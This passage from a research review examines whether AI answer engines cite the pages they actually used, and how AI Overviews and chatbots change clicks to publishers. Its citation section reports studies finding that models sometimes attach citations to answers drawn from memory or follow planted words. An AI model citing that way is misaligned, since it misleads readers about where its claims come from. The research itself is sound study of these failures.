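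Removal methods also have trouble when the model has already learned what a page says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared influence rankings before and after fine-tuning models on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the page contains the same evidence either way. One could also say that the methods are right, because a page that makes no difference to the answer did not cause it. But a reader checking a claim cares more about which page contains the evidence than about which page changed the answer. And if a publisher's page was also in the training data, a low score misses its earlier contribution.

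### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere built for RAG. The model used five Wikipedia passages to answer real questions, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for anything, so a citation to the altered passage suggests that the model chooses citations by matching words.

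The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract gives the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it is better understood as how often a test designed to induce unfaithful citations succeeded. Ordinary citations could be unfaithful much less often.

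Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They also measured how often the model cites the passage without the planted phrase, a comparison the earlier test lacked. For relevant but uncited passages, this rate was zero by design, so the planted phrase explained every citation. With the phrase, the model cited these passages 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% of the time on a set that used web text. The web figure may be the best guide to answer engines, though Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the type of page or the longer answers explained the lower rate.

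In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still there.

The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but 100% of the time without it, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the particular claim, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the chosen phrase only, so citations elsewhere in the answer may not explain their 55%, but they ran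 no such comparison.

The planting test shows how easily a citation can move from the page that explains a phrase to a page that repeats it. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the passage about Ledger may well have shaped the answer both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that the model was following an instruction to answer from the passages, one of which now contained the words.

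### Changing a fact to expose memory

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether a model was answering from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The new answer would contain the false number if the model used the passages, and the original if it relied on memory. For instance, when they changed the year in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages, but when they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote 1967.

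The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation anyway.

These rates are higher when the false year is less plausible. Abbas and colleagues got 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models they tried when they moved the year by two to five years, and 16.3% and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. An early version of the test also left the true year visible in some passage titles, which raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

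Models usually followed the page even when they could answer without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and in 191 of these it still gave the false one. This suggests that most citations in such systems point to text that the model used. But commercial engines, which Abbas and colleagues did not test, run far larger models, and the rise within the Qwen family hints that these might rely more on memory.

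Abbas and colleagues tested four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. None was much better than guessing at identifying claims the model had made from memory. The researchers argue that such checks must fail because a post-rationalised citation, one added to fit an answer the model already had, agrees with the claim. But the cited passages in this experiment gave a different number from the claim, which a good checker should have noticed, so the result mostly shows that these programs are bad with numbers. The argument still holds for ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually agree and there is no mismatch to find.

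*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined what causes Llama-3.1-8B to cite a document. The researchers asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and supplied either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which ones affected whether the model cited the document. A match between the name in the question and the name in the document had a strong effect. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so the process that produces citations may be somewhat separate from the one that produces answers. If so, two pages about Uganda would both provide the match, whichever one the model used for its answer. The study did not trace how the model produces the answer, so this is only a plausible interpretation of results from one small model.

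### Cited pages that leave little trace

A page can win a citation and still contribute almost nothing to the text. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, call the first step selection and the second absorption. They analysed answers to 602 prompts and gave each cited page that they could download an influence score:

influence = 0.20 × min(*r*/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − *f*) + 0.20 × *c* + 0.25 × *t* + 0.20 × *g*

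Here *r* is the number of times the answer refers to the page, *f* is how far into the answer the first reference comes, and *c* is the share of paragraphs that refer to the page. To measure shared wording, *t* compares vocabulary, giving rare words more weight, and *g* is the average overlap in two-word and three-word sequences.

| Engine | Mean pages cited per prompt | Mean influence per page |
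|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google (AI Overviews and Gemini) | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

ChatGPT cited fewer than half as many pages as Perplexity, but its average cited page scored four times as high. The formula may explain some of this gap, because when an answer cites fewer pages, each one tends to appear in a larger share of the paragraphs. The engines often cited news sites, but news pages scored only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias. Models also learn a lot of encyclopedia text in training, so some of the overlap between encyclopedia pages and answers could come from memory. The score measures resemblance, and Zhang and colleagues do not present it as proof that a page influenced the answer.

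For a publisher that depends on visits, being selected as a citation matters more than how much of the page's content the answer absorbs, because a page without a link gets no visits from the answer. Tian and colleagues therefore optimise pages for citation alone.

### Attempts to make models cite better

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that support it. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design. Citing while writing makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them, as tests of Command R+ showed.

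Training could help if it rewarded faithful citation. Khan and Bhuyan compared their Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the three cited more faithfully, and one, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on web text. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also worked from fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried it.

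Most other methods for training models to cite, or for correcting citations afterwards, aim to make the cited text support the claims better. SelfCite is closer to what faithfulness requires, because it rewards citing text that is necessary and sufficient for the answer. Abbas and colleagues tested how well necessity and sufficiency separate claims drawn from a model's memory and claims drawn from a page. Given one claim of each kind, sufficiency would identify the one from memory 67% of the time and necessity 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on these rewards might therefore learn only a little about where its claims come from.

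The researchers' own best detector, which compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, scored 79%. That was still not good enough for putting warnings on suspicious citations, because at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory and the warnings misled more often than they helped. When a missed case counted five times as much as a false alarm, flagging about a third of the claims reduced the weighted total of errors by 46% for the largest Qwen model, the best result.

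The largest measured gains come from adjusting a model's internals. Van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components linked to citation by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions. Weakening some components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On questions that need several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right set from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still far too low to be useful. These tests measured whether the model cited a relevant document, which it can do without having used that document.

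### What accurate links can still get wrong

The answer about tomatoes might link to a university's guide, a seed merchant and the gardening magazine, with each page supporting the sentence beside it. But the university may have supplied most of the advice, while the merchant's page only confirmed information the model already had from training. Listing the pages as equals would then misrepresent how much each contributed, even though every link is accurate.

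Even perfectly faithful citations would not help the gardener if the model drew on the magazine's reprint, because tests of influence can at best identify the page the model used. An engine would need other evidence to credit the gardener, such as publication dates or the magazine's acknowledgement of its source.

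## Experiments and surveys with users: how often they go on to the source

Even an accurate citation brings no visit unless the reader follows it. A site's own records can't show how many readers an AI answer kept away, because visits rise and fall for many other reasons. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) isolated the effect with an experiment that randomly assigned who saw Google's AI Overviews.

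### Hiding AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All said they used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed every AI Overview for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

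When the extension hid an overview, it moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension still recorded when Google would have shown an overview, on about 42% of searches, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when they didn't, a loss of 38% according to the April 2026 draft. The share of zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results, rose from 54% to 72%, a relative increase of 33%.

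Agarwal and Sen revised these figures in June. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the revised figures are a 39.8% loss of clicks and a 34.5% increase in zero-click searches. For 1,000 searches that trigger an overview, the original and revised figures work out as follows.

| Per 1,000 searches | April, overview hidden | April, overview shown | June, overview hidden | June, overview shown |
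|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites | 610 | 380 | 620 | 370 |
| Searches with no such click | 540 | 720 | 540 | 730 |
| Searches with at least one | 460 | 280 | 460 | 270 |

Websites lose 230 clicks to the overview in the draft and 250 in the revision. Both versions cover the same 770 people, but the draft includes 70,132 searches and the revision 68,089. The researchers seem to have dropped about 3% of the searches, which would shift the averages slightly, though PPC Land gives no reason for the change. The shift is small compared with the experiment's margin of error. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those with hidden overviews made 7.6 more clicks each on the affected searches, and the draft's standard error implies a range of roughly 3.6 to 11.5.

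The table also shows that people who clicked at all opened 1.3 to 1.4 pages per search, with or without an overview. The overview therefore reduced clicks mainly by making people less likely to leave Google.

Most searches triggered no overview, so the effect on total traffic was smaller. Across all searches, people made 0.64 clicks per search with overviews hidden and 0.52 with them shown, a loss of 19%. They didn't make up for this by searching more. Ad clicks didn't change, but they were so rare (about 0.02 per affected search) that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

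### What random assignment adds

In the group that used Google as normal, searches that showed an overview drew an average of 0.38 clicks, compared with 0.63 for searches that didn't. A simpler study that made only this comparison could overstate the overview's effect, because Google chooses which searches get one and people may click less on those anyway. For example, someone who asks how long to boil an egg may be happy with a number, while someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit the bank's website.

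With overviews hidden, the two kinds of search drew similar numbers of clicks, 0.61 and 0.66, so the overview itself accounts for most of the gap. The simple comparison would have been nearly right, but nobody could have known that without the experiment. As a check, the two groups also clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing.

According to PPC Land, the June revision also separates searches by purpose. In searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, people clicked 0.26 more times per search when the extension hid the overview. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, though they had fewer of these searches.

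### Why the top of the page matters

More than 80% of the overviews appeared above all the ordinary results. Hiding one in that position raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding an overview that appeared lower down made no difference, with 0.68 clicks when it was visible and 0.69 when it wasn't. The page ranked first lost the most clicks, receiving 0.23 per search without an overview above it and 0.12 with one.

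In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested that people focus on whatever is at the top of the page, so they stop if an overview there answers their question but are just as happy to use the links when there is no overview.

An overview at the top both answers the question and pushes the links down the screen, though. The extension reversed both effects, so the experiment can't separate them. A test that put something equally large but uninformative above the results would help show how much of the loss comes from the answer itself.

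Moving every overview down the page might not restore the lost clicks. Google decides where each overview appears, and it may place overviews lower when people are likely to want a website anyway. Only an experiment that moved overviews at random could settle this.

### Satisfaction, and the visits that went missing

After two weeks, the two groups gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the search experience.

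The satisfaction survey is weaker evidence than the click counts. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that an overview might save a little effort each time, and that people might not remember this two weeks later. The survey could detect large changes, since people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale, but it may have missed small ones. People are also bad at judging the value of something they didn't know was gone.

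The visits lost to overviews looked much like the others. In the revised results, people whose overviews were hidden were no more likely to go back to Google or leave a page within ten seconds than people who could see them, and they spent about as long on each page. Google has argued that the clicks it sends from pages with overviews are higher quality, but if overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, people whose overviews were hidden should have made more of those visits. Agarwal and Sen couldn't see whether visitors bought anything or subscribed, so they can't say how much money each lost click was worth.

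Agarwal and Sen's results also come from desktop computers only. In a 2025 usability study described by The Decoder, clicks were about two-thirds lower on desktop and nearly half lower on mobile when an overview appeared. Phone users also clicked links inside the overview more often than desktop users did (19% against 7.4%). The loss on phones could therefore be somewhat smaller than the one Agarwal and Sen measured.

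The participants were also unusual in that they were paid to let researchers track their browsing and had to have visited at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. Occasional users might rely on overviews either more or less than they did. The sample was too small to measure effects on particular types of publisher.

Two weeks is a short time, but there is some evidence that the effect lasts longer. About 60% of participants kept the extension after they were paid, and the researchers then swapped the two main groups, hiding overviews from people who had been seeing them and showing them to people who had not. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent with those from the first period. Over several years, though, people might learn to scroll past overviews or come to trust them more.

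### AI Mode and the people who left

The people sent to AI Mode clicked even less. In the draft, they made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as normal, and 70% of their searches led to no outside click, compared with 60%. The researchers counted a whole conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search. This would tend to raise their clicks per search, so the true difference could be larger.

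It could also be much smaller, because many people in this group dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension. Others added a code to their searches that made Google return a plain page of links, and the researchers counted them as having dropped out from that moment. Far fewer people dropped out of the other two groups.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose 100 people start in AI Mode. Half like visiting websites and click 0.8 times per search, and the other half click 0.2 times, for an average of 0.5. If 30 of those who click more stop using AI Mode, the average among the remaining 70 falls to 0.37, even though nobody's clicking habits have changed. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable if one kind of person is more likely to leave one of them.

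Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. Participants also had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a complicated question may well behave differently. AI Mode probably sends fewer readers to websites than ordinary search does, but 0.36 is not a reliable estimate of how many.

### AI answers on a newspaper's own site

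In October and November 2024, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its website's search function. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers. About 29% of them saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles above the ordinary results. The rest saw only the ordinary results.

Readers who got AI answers went straight to a cited article after 14.3% of their searches. This figure may overstate how often citations led readers to articles, because the researchers counted an article as cited if any answer in the same session had linked to it, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results below.

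Clicks on the cited articles didn't fully replace the clicks that ordinary results lost. Users went next to an ordinary result after 52.9% of searches without AI answers and 32.1% of searches with them. Overall, users opened 1.00 articles per search without AI answers and 0.81 with them, a drop of 18.9%.

But readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often, so each opened 4.9% more articles in total. Every extra search gave the *Post* another chance to interest them in its own articles. On Google, an extra search might benefit any publisher or none, and Agarwal and Sen found no extra searches there. AI answers may therefore not reduce a newspaper's readership when they appear on its own site, although they do when they appear on Google.

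The 4.9% gain is less certain than the fall per search, which was nearly a fifth. The gain's margin of error runs from 1.3% to 8.7%. Because the gain is small, it could also more easily be due to slight differences between the two groups before the test began, though adjusting for those differences gave similar results.

### Do more prominent citations bring more visits?

Links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If that share applies to the 380 clicks in the example above, the overview's links supplied about 30 clicks per 1,000 searches, far fewer than the 230 that the overview took away. Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links more prominent, but they didn't test this. Agarwal told Seufert that Google had begun doing this, for instance by showing links in a carousel, and that nobody yet knew the effect.

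Two experiments with a chatbot suggest that prominence alone may not help much. In the first, He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a political or scientific controversy and write a short essay. The chatbot ran on Perplexity's Sonar Pro model. One group saw no sources, and the other four saw them in different ways:

- a collapsible list, which hid the details until the reader opened it
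- hover cards, which showed a preview when the mouse passed over a citation
- a footer, which listed every source under the answer
- a sidebar, which showed each source next to the sentence that cited it.

People moved the mouse over source cards about 25 times with the footer or sidebar, and about four or five times with the collapsible list or hover cards. But most people never clicked on a source. The collapsible list averaged the most clicks per person, 0.85, and hover cards the fewest, 0.32. He and Liu give no significance test for clicks, so this difference might be due to chance.

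The second experiment, in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), had 372 participants and provides firmer evidence. This time everyone had to cite at least four sources in their essay.

| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover cards | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
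| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Citations in their essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The display that showed the least about the sources again led people to open the most sources, and this time the differences were statistically significant. One likely reason is that a card with a title, a site name and an extract already tells people what they want to know, so it can replace a visit just as the answer can. People with hover cards cited more than five sources on average but opened only about one, so they must have cited most of them without reading the pages.

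A larger or more informative citation doesn't necessarily bring more visits, so regulators who want to restore traffic would need to test designs by counting clicks. These results don't show that hiding citations would help publishers, though. Both experiments involved essay writing, and people who only want a quick answer might never open a collapsed list.

Designs that help readers could reduce visits to sources. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that unfold inside the answer, first to an extract from the source and then to the evidence that the extract cites. In a laboratory study, people using this design made much better corrections to AI-written claims and remembered the evidence they had seen. Because they could do this without leaving the answer, readers might give a researcher's work more careful attention than usual but not visit the source.

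### What people say they do

People report following sources much more often than these experiments suggest. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, 54% of people said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the previous week. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Younger people were more likely to say they clicked.

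The Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only about 4% of people in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. This doesn't show that chatbot users hardly ever click, because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only about 10% of people worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

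Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through, Press Gazette reports. Since 42% of 10% is about 4%, the low overall figure mostly reflects how few people get news this way. Common reasons for clicking were to verify a fact (44%) and to check the source (43%), according to The Decoder. This suggests that clicks are most common when an answer seems doubtful or important, and that sources for routine answers get few visitors.

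Recorded behaviour shows far less clicking than people report. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses Pew Research Center browsing data, in which people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen's data imply about three clicks per hundred searches with an AI Overview. If the third of people who say they consistently click opened a source after only half of their AI answers, and nobody else ever did, there would be a click after about 17% of answers, assuming everyone saw the same number. That is several times the observed rate.

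He and Liu's first experiment falls between the two. Participants asked the chatbot nearly five questions each and clicked 0.32 to 0.85 times on average, which is 7 to 18 clicks per hundred answers. They knew that researchers were studying them and had instructions to use credible sources, so they had more reason to check than ordinary users do.

Some of the gap between surveys and records probably arises because people misremember what they did. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's 2026 report, also warns that people may describe what they think they ought to do. Other respondents may be counting clicks on the ordinary results below an overview, which are much more common than clicks on its citations.

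Survey respondents may also be reporting how often they check sources when the answer matters to them, not how often they check overall. Someone who sees 50 AI answers a week might check sources for the three that concern their health or money and ignore them for film times and spellings. They could reasonably say they often check sources, even though the websites behind the other 47 answers would get no visit.

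## Traffic records: what has happened to visits and to publishers' behaviour

Publishers argued with Google about lost readers long before AI answers existed. Google News is an aggregator: it collects headlines from many newspapers, each with a link and a sentence or two of the article. Newspapers feared that people would skim the headlines without opening the articles. Google and other aggregators replied that they helped people find articles. Economists call an aggregator a substitute for newspapers if it takes their readers, and a complement if it brings them more.

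### What happened when Google News closed in Spain

A Spanish law let newspapers charge aggregators for showing extracts, and didn't allow them to waive the fee. Google closed its Spanish news service on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. Athey, Mobius and Pal studied the closure in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), using browsing records from Spanish users of Microsoft products. They matched each Google News user with someone who had never used the service but read the same kinds and amount of news once it was gone. If the two had the same tastes, any difference in their reading before the closure came from Google News.

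The closure reduced page views on publishers' sites by 10% among former Google News users. Small publishers bore most of the loss. Large publishers had more visits to their front pages and fewer to their articles, with no significant change overall. The former users also read less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite newspapers covered poorly, which suggests that Google News had been helping them find such stories.

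Microsoft, which ran its own aggregator, supported this research, but a separate study using different data had similar results. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller outlets. In Germany, publishers could choose whether Google News showed their extracts. The outlets that opted out had no significant loss of visits as a group, but those owned by the publisher Axel Springer lost 8%.

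In *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, Chiou and Tucker studied a contract dispute that removed Associated Press articles from Google News for about seven weeks in 2010. Compared with users of Yahoo News, which kept the articles, Google News users became less likely to go on to other sites for related coverage.

Aggregators therefore seem to have brought publishers more readers than they took. But someone who wanted more than a sentence or two still had to open the article. If a headline about a bank failure makes people curious, a paragraph explaining why the bank failed may satisfy them. Researchers can't tell from the Google News studies whether AI answers help or hurt publishers, so they have had to look at new traffic records.

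### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but didn't start introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. For German and French separately, the researchers compared about half a million English articles with the same articles in that language, from December 2023 to December 2024.

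Their method, difference-in-differences, compares a group affected by an event with a similar group that wasn't. The change in the unaffected group estimates what would have happened anyway. Any further change in the affected group is the effect of the event.

| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
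| English (articles matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (articles matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits fell in every language, so most of the fall in English had nothing to do with AI Overviews. English articles kept 84.3% of their earlier visits and German ones 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.945, so English articles had about 5.5% fewer visits than the German trend would predict. The same calculation with French gives a loss of 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan get these results from the model

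E[visits] = exp(*a* + *m* + β × English × After),

where *a* is a constant for each article in each language, *m* is a constant for each month, and the last term applies only to English articles from May 2024. The effect is exp(β) − 1. With β = −0.0561 for the German comparison, this is −5.45%.

The October 2026 revision of the study estimates that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. An earlier version put the loss at about 15%, and some later papers still repeat that figure.

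The result depends on the assumption that visits in the different languages would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews, and there were only five months of earlier data to check this. The loss stops being statistically clear if the trends later drifted apart by more than about 40% of the largest shift seen between German and English before May, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese, which stops before AI Overviews reached Japan in August 2024, gives a loss of 16.5%. Every comparison shows a loss, but its size varies a lot with the comparison language.

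The 5% loss is compatible with the much larger 38% loss that Agarwal and Sen measured in their experiment, because the two figures have different denominators. The experiment counted only searches with an overview, while the Wikipedia figure covers all search visits from all countries. If overviews appeared on a fifth of American searches and cut clicks by 38%, and 40% of readers were American, English Wikipedia would lose about 3% of its search visits.

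The Wikipedia estimate also leaves out some indirect losses. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from people following links between its articles, so losing a visitor to one article can also mean losing views of others.

### Pew's browsing panel

The often-quoted figures on AI Overviews come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults shared their browsing records, which contained 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

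These differences could partly reflect the kinds of search that get an overview. Overviews appeared for about 60% of searches beginning with a question word and 53% of searches with ten words or more, but only 8% of those with one or two words. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still about half as high when an overview appeared, though the gap narrowed for longer searches. The researchers do not claim that overviews caused the difference. The randomised experiment is better evidence of a causal effect.

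Pew's percentages are probably too low. The panel searched in March, but Pew collected the result pages in April by rerunning the searches. If Google's results had changed by then, Pew would have counted a click on a result that was no longer there as leaving Google for some other site. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which recorded clicks as they happened, the equivalent shares were 28% and 46%. The studies agree fairly well on the relative drop, 47% in Pew's data and 39% in the experiment, but Pew's 8% and 15% are not good estimates of how often people click.

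### How often ChatGPT sends people to websites

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compares website visits from ChatGPT and Google, using desktop browsing records from American households. The records run from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was gradually giving all its users access to web search. Users visited an outside website during 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never visited a website from it in those ten months, compared with about a tenth of households that used Google.

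A session here means one conversation, with a new session starting after a break of more than an hour. Many conversations involve no search, because people also ask ChatGPT to write emails or fix code, so the 5.4% doesn't measure how often people follow links when ChatGPT has searched the web. When Shi and colleagues compared the two services within the same household, and between moments when the household was browsing similar kinds of websites, the gap remained around 30 percentage points. Differences in who uses ChatGPT and what they were doing therefore don't fully explain it.

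Shi and colleagues counted 168,111 visits from 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, or 41 per hundred, compared with 51 per hundred Google queries. Yet only 5.4% of the ChatGPT sessions led to a visit. If all the visits came from those sessions, they averaged more than seven each, while Google queries that led to a visit averaged fewer than two. A few people may use ChatGPT for long research tasks and open many links. Or the researchers may have been unable to match some visits to a session, in which case the true share would be higher than 5.4%.

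Compared with Google, ChatGPT also sent a larger share of its referrals to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points), software tools (8.8) and academic research (5.4), and a smaller share to sites that depend on advertising (by 27.5 points). A newspaper that sells advertising may therefore gain little even if ChatGPT starts sending many more visitors overall.

ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated on a few large websites than Google's. Small publishers may still get very few visits from ChatGPT, because it sends little traffic overall. Individual households that followed at least five links from each service in a week also visited a narrower set of sites through ChatGPT than through Google.

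The study covers only desktop computers and ends in July 2025. Over the ten months, the monthly share of ChatGPT sessions that led to a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of nearly 6.7%, so an average for the period may already understate the current share. ChatGPT has also become a much more important search service. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

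### Do people who use chatbots search less?

Visits from ChatGPT matter less to a website if ChatGPT users go on searching Google as before. The evidence on this once seemed contradictory. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 American households that started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. About 20 weeks after starting, these households were making over 20% fewer searches than before. Visits to the most popular websites held up, while smaller sites lost traffic.

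Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Beyond Search*, using data up to the end of 2024. People who started using chatbots searched more for a short time and went on to visit more distinct websites. In a newer sample of 308 people, browsing sessions that used both a chatbot and a search engine covered 20.8 websites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about six for a chatbot alone.

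These results may reflect why people start using chatbots. Someone who has just started a job hunt or a university course will probably use chatbots, search engines and new websites more, even if the chatbot replaces some of their searches. Long sessions also tend to include more websites, whatever tools people use. A visit to a new website also doesn't help the sites whose pages the chatbot used.

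Shi and colleagues found both an early increase and a later decrease in searching among the same households. In the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use, households made about nine more searches a week than expected from the comparison group. By weeks 20 to 30 they were making about 14 fewer, a fall of 39% from their earlier average. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how chatbots affect searching, depending on whether they focus on the first month or wait half a year.

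Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that answered from training alone. Almost none of the chatbots in Padilla and colleagues' data could fetch web pages, and Gholami and colleagues' data end two months after ChatGPT gained search. To isolate the effect of search, Shi and colleagues studied the change on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to people without an account. They compared 945 households already using ChatGPT without an account to 429 using Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but ordinary searches showed no detectable change overall. Households that had previously searched relatively little made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%, while those that had searched more showed no clear change.

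Because OpenAI chose the date, this is better evidence than a comparison based on when people decided to start using a chatbot. But the overall estimate is still imprecise, as it is compatible with a rise or fall of nearly four searches a week.

### Reddit's extra comments

AI answers can also bring attention to a site. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 Reddit communities. They used communities with adult content as the comparison group, because Google's rules keep these out of AI Overviews but still allow them in ordinary results. Their starting date was 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries.

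General communities gained about 12% in both daily comments and people commenting, relative to adult ones. The gains were larger in communities about opinions and personal experience, at 17.6 extra comments a day, than in those about facts, at 7.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a summary can supply a fact but can't replace a discussion. For example, someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read what residents say, even though a summary is enough to find out the capital of France.

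Experience-based communities largely lost their advantage after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. Their advantage in comments turned slightly negative, and their advantage in the number of commenters fell by 59%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to AI Mode's follow-up questions, which let people get more detail without leaving Google.

The study measured comments, not visits. Most people who read Reddit don't comment, so a site could lose many casual readers and still get more comments. The comparison with adult communities is also imperfect. General communities went from 105.4 to 114.5 comments a day, while adult ones fell from 32.3 to 28.8, so more than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from the decline in the comparison group. Anything else that favoured general communities after August 2024, such as a better position in Google's ordinary results, would look like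 an effect of AI Overviews.

Even if the estimate is right, Reddit may be unusual. It has a data agreement with Google, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that overviews cite it often, although it doesn't usually top the ordinary results. An overview could therefore make Reddit more visible. Wikipedia had less visibility to gain and more clicks to lose because it already ranked near the top.

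### Google's case that websites can benefit

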